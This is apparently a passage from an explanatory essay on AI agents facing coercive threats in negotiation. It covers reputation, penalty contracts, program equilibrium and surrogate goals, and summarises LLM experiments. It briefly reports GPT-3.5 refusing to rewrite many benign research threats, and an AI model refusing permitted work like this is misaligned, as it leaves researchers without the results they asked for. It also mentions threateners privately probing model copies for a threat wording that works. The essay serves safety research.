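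- **A stable disposition.** In Pal and colleagues' experiments, retaliation survived every competitive or neutral instruction, but some cooperative ones made models tolerate exploitation.
- **Willingness to bear the harm.** GPT-4 gave up money to reject low offers, but most of the retaliation in prisoner's dilemmas cost the model nothing in the current round.

An agent's policy of refusing coerced deals is hard for others to observe. If the policy deters threats, the agent's record may contain no refusals and look the same as the record of an agent that nobody has tried to threaten. Victims who give in also have reason to hide it. Counterparts would need to know which threats the agent faced and how each one ended, and an operator could leave out the embarrassing cases.

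If counterparts treat 1,000 copies of a model as one player, a refusal by one copy protects the others, so the benefit of refusing can exceed the harm from the threat being carried out, even if that copy never meets the threatener again. However, one copy giving in could damage the reputation of all 1,000. A threatener could also test threats on its own copy of the model to find a wording that works, without leaving any public record.

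### Making refusal binding

An agent without a reliable reputation could use a commitment device, an arrangement that changes its options or their payoffs. Suppose the agent signs a contract to pay a penalty f to a third party whenever it gives in to a threat. Paying the threatener then costs 4 + f, so refusing is cheaper if f is above 6. Such a contract works even in the last round, and a threatener who reads it has no reason to expect payment.

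The device works only if someone can detect secret payments and collect the penalty, and if the parties cannot cancel the contract once a threat arrives. Even then, a threatener could raise the threatened harm. With a penalty of 7, an agent that pays loses 11 in total, so a threat of 12 would work again. If the threatener never learns of the contract, the agent may refuse and suffer harm that it would otherwise have paid to avoid.

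Players can also commit through computer programs. In program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. A program could refuse all coerced demands, and a threatener's program could confirm this before deciding whether to threaten. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* starts from this idea. In its bargaining phase, two AI agents credibly report what they demand and what each would do if they failed to agree.

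Credible reports of this kind are difficult to produce for a language model. Nobody can reliably predict from its billions of weights how a model will answer every possible threat, and the operator can still change the prompt. A short program that the model writes in advance, as in the experiments by Willis, Du and colleagues, would be easier to check. But the program would need a rule for recognising coercion, and coercion is much harder to recognise in a free-form negotiation than in a game with two moves. Too broad a rule will make the agent reject ordinary hard bargaining, while threateners will reword their threats to get around one that is too narrow.

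### Giving threateners a harmless target

A surrogate goal reduces the damage from threats without making the agent refuse more of them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as it does about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her cost and her chance of success are the same, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business suffers no harm.

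In the threat game, carrying out the surrogate threat would leave the threatener, Alice, with −2 as before, but the victim with 0 instead of −10. The agent still has to respond as if the harm were 10. If it refused more often because the harm wasn't real, Alice would do better by making the original threat, so she must believe that the agent cares equally about both. She would then be indifferent between them, so Bob could also make the agent slightly less willing to yield to the original threat to give her a reason to choose the harmless one.

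A surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, as a commitment never to give in would, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to judge how likely she is to make threats. But the agent still gives in whenever it would have before, so a surrogate goal would not give it a reputation for refusing.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether models could adopt a surrogate goal in 101 written scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They compared three main methods:

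- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step procedure had a model detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and then answer the rewritten version in a fresh prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals.

Fine-tuning matched the model's responses to ordinary threats most closely. The three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios that involved burning money without any threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The procedure was less reliable with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

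The preliminary tests are more relevant to refusal. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, so Oesterheld and colleagues lengthened the prompt until the answers varied. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to serious ones. The researchers added instructions against this too. The main experiment's rates of giving in therefore depend on a prompt designed to produce varied answers, and don't show what the models would do without it.

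The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and each scenario contained a single threat with no later rounds. No model played the threatener, so the results don't show whether an opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. A more direct test would let one agent choose between the two threats over many rounds and see how the other agent responded each time.
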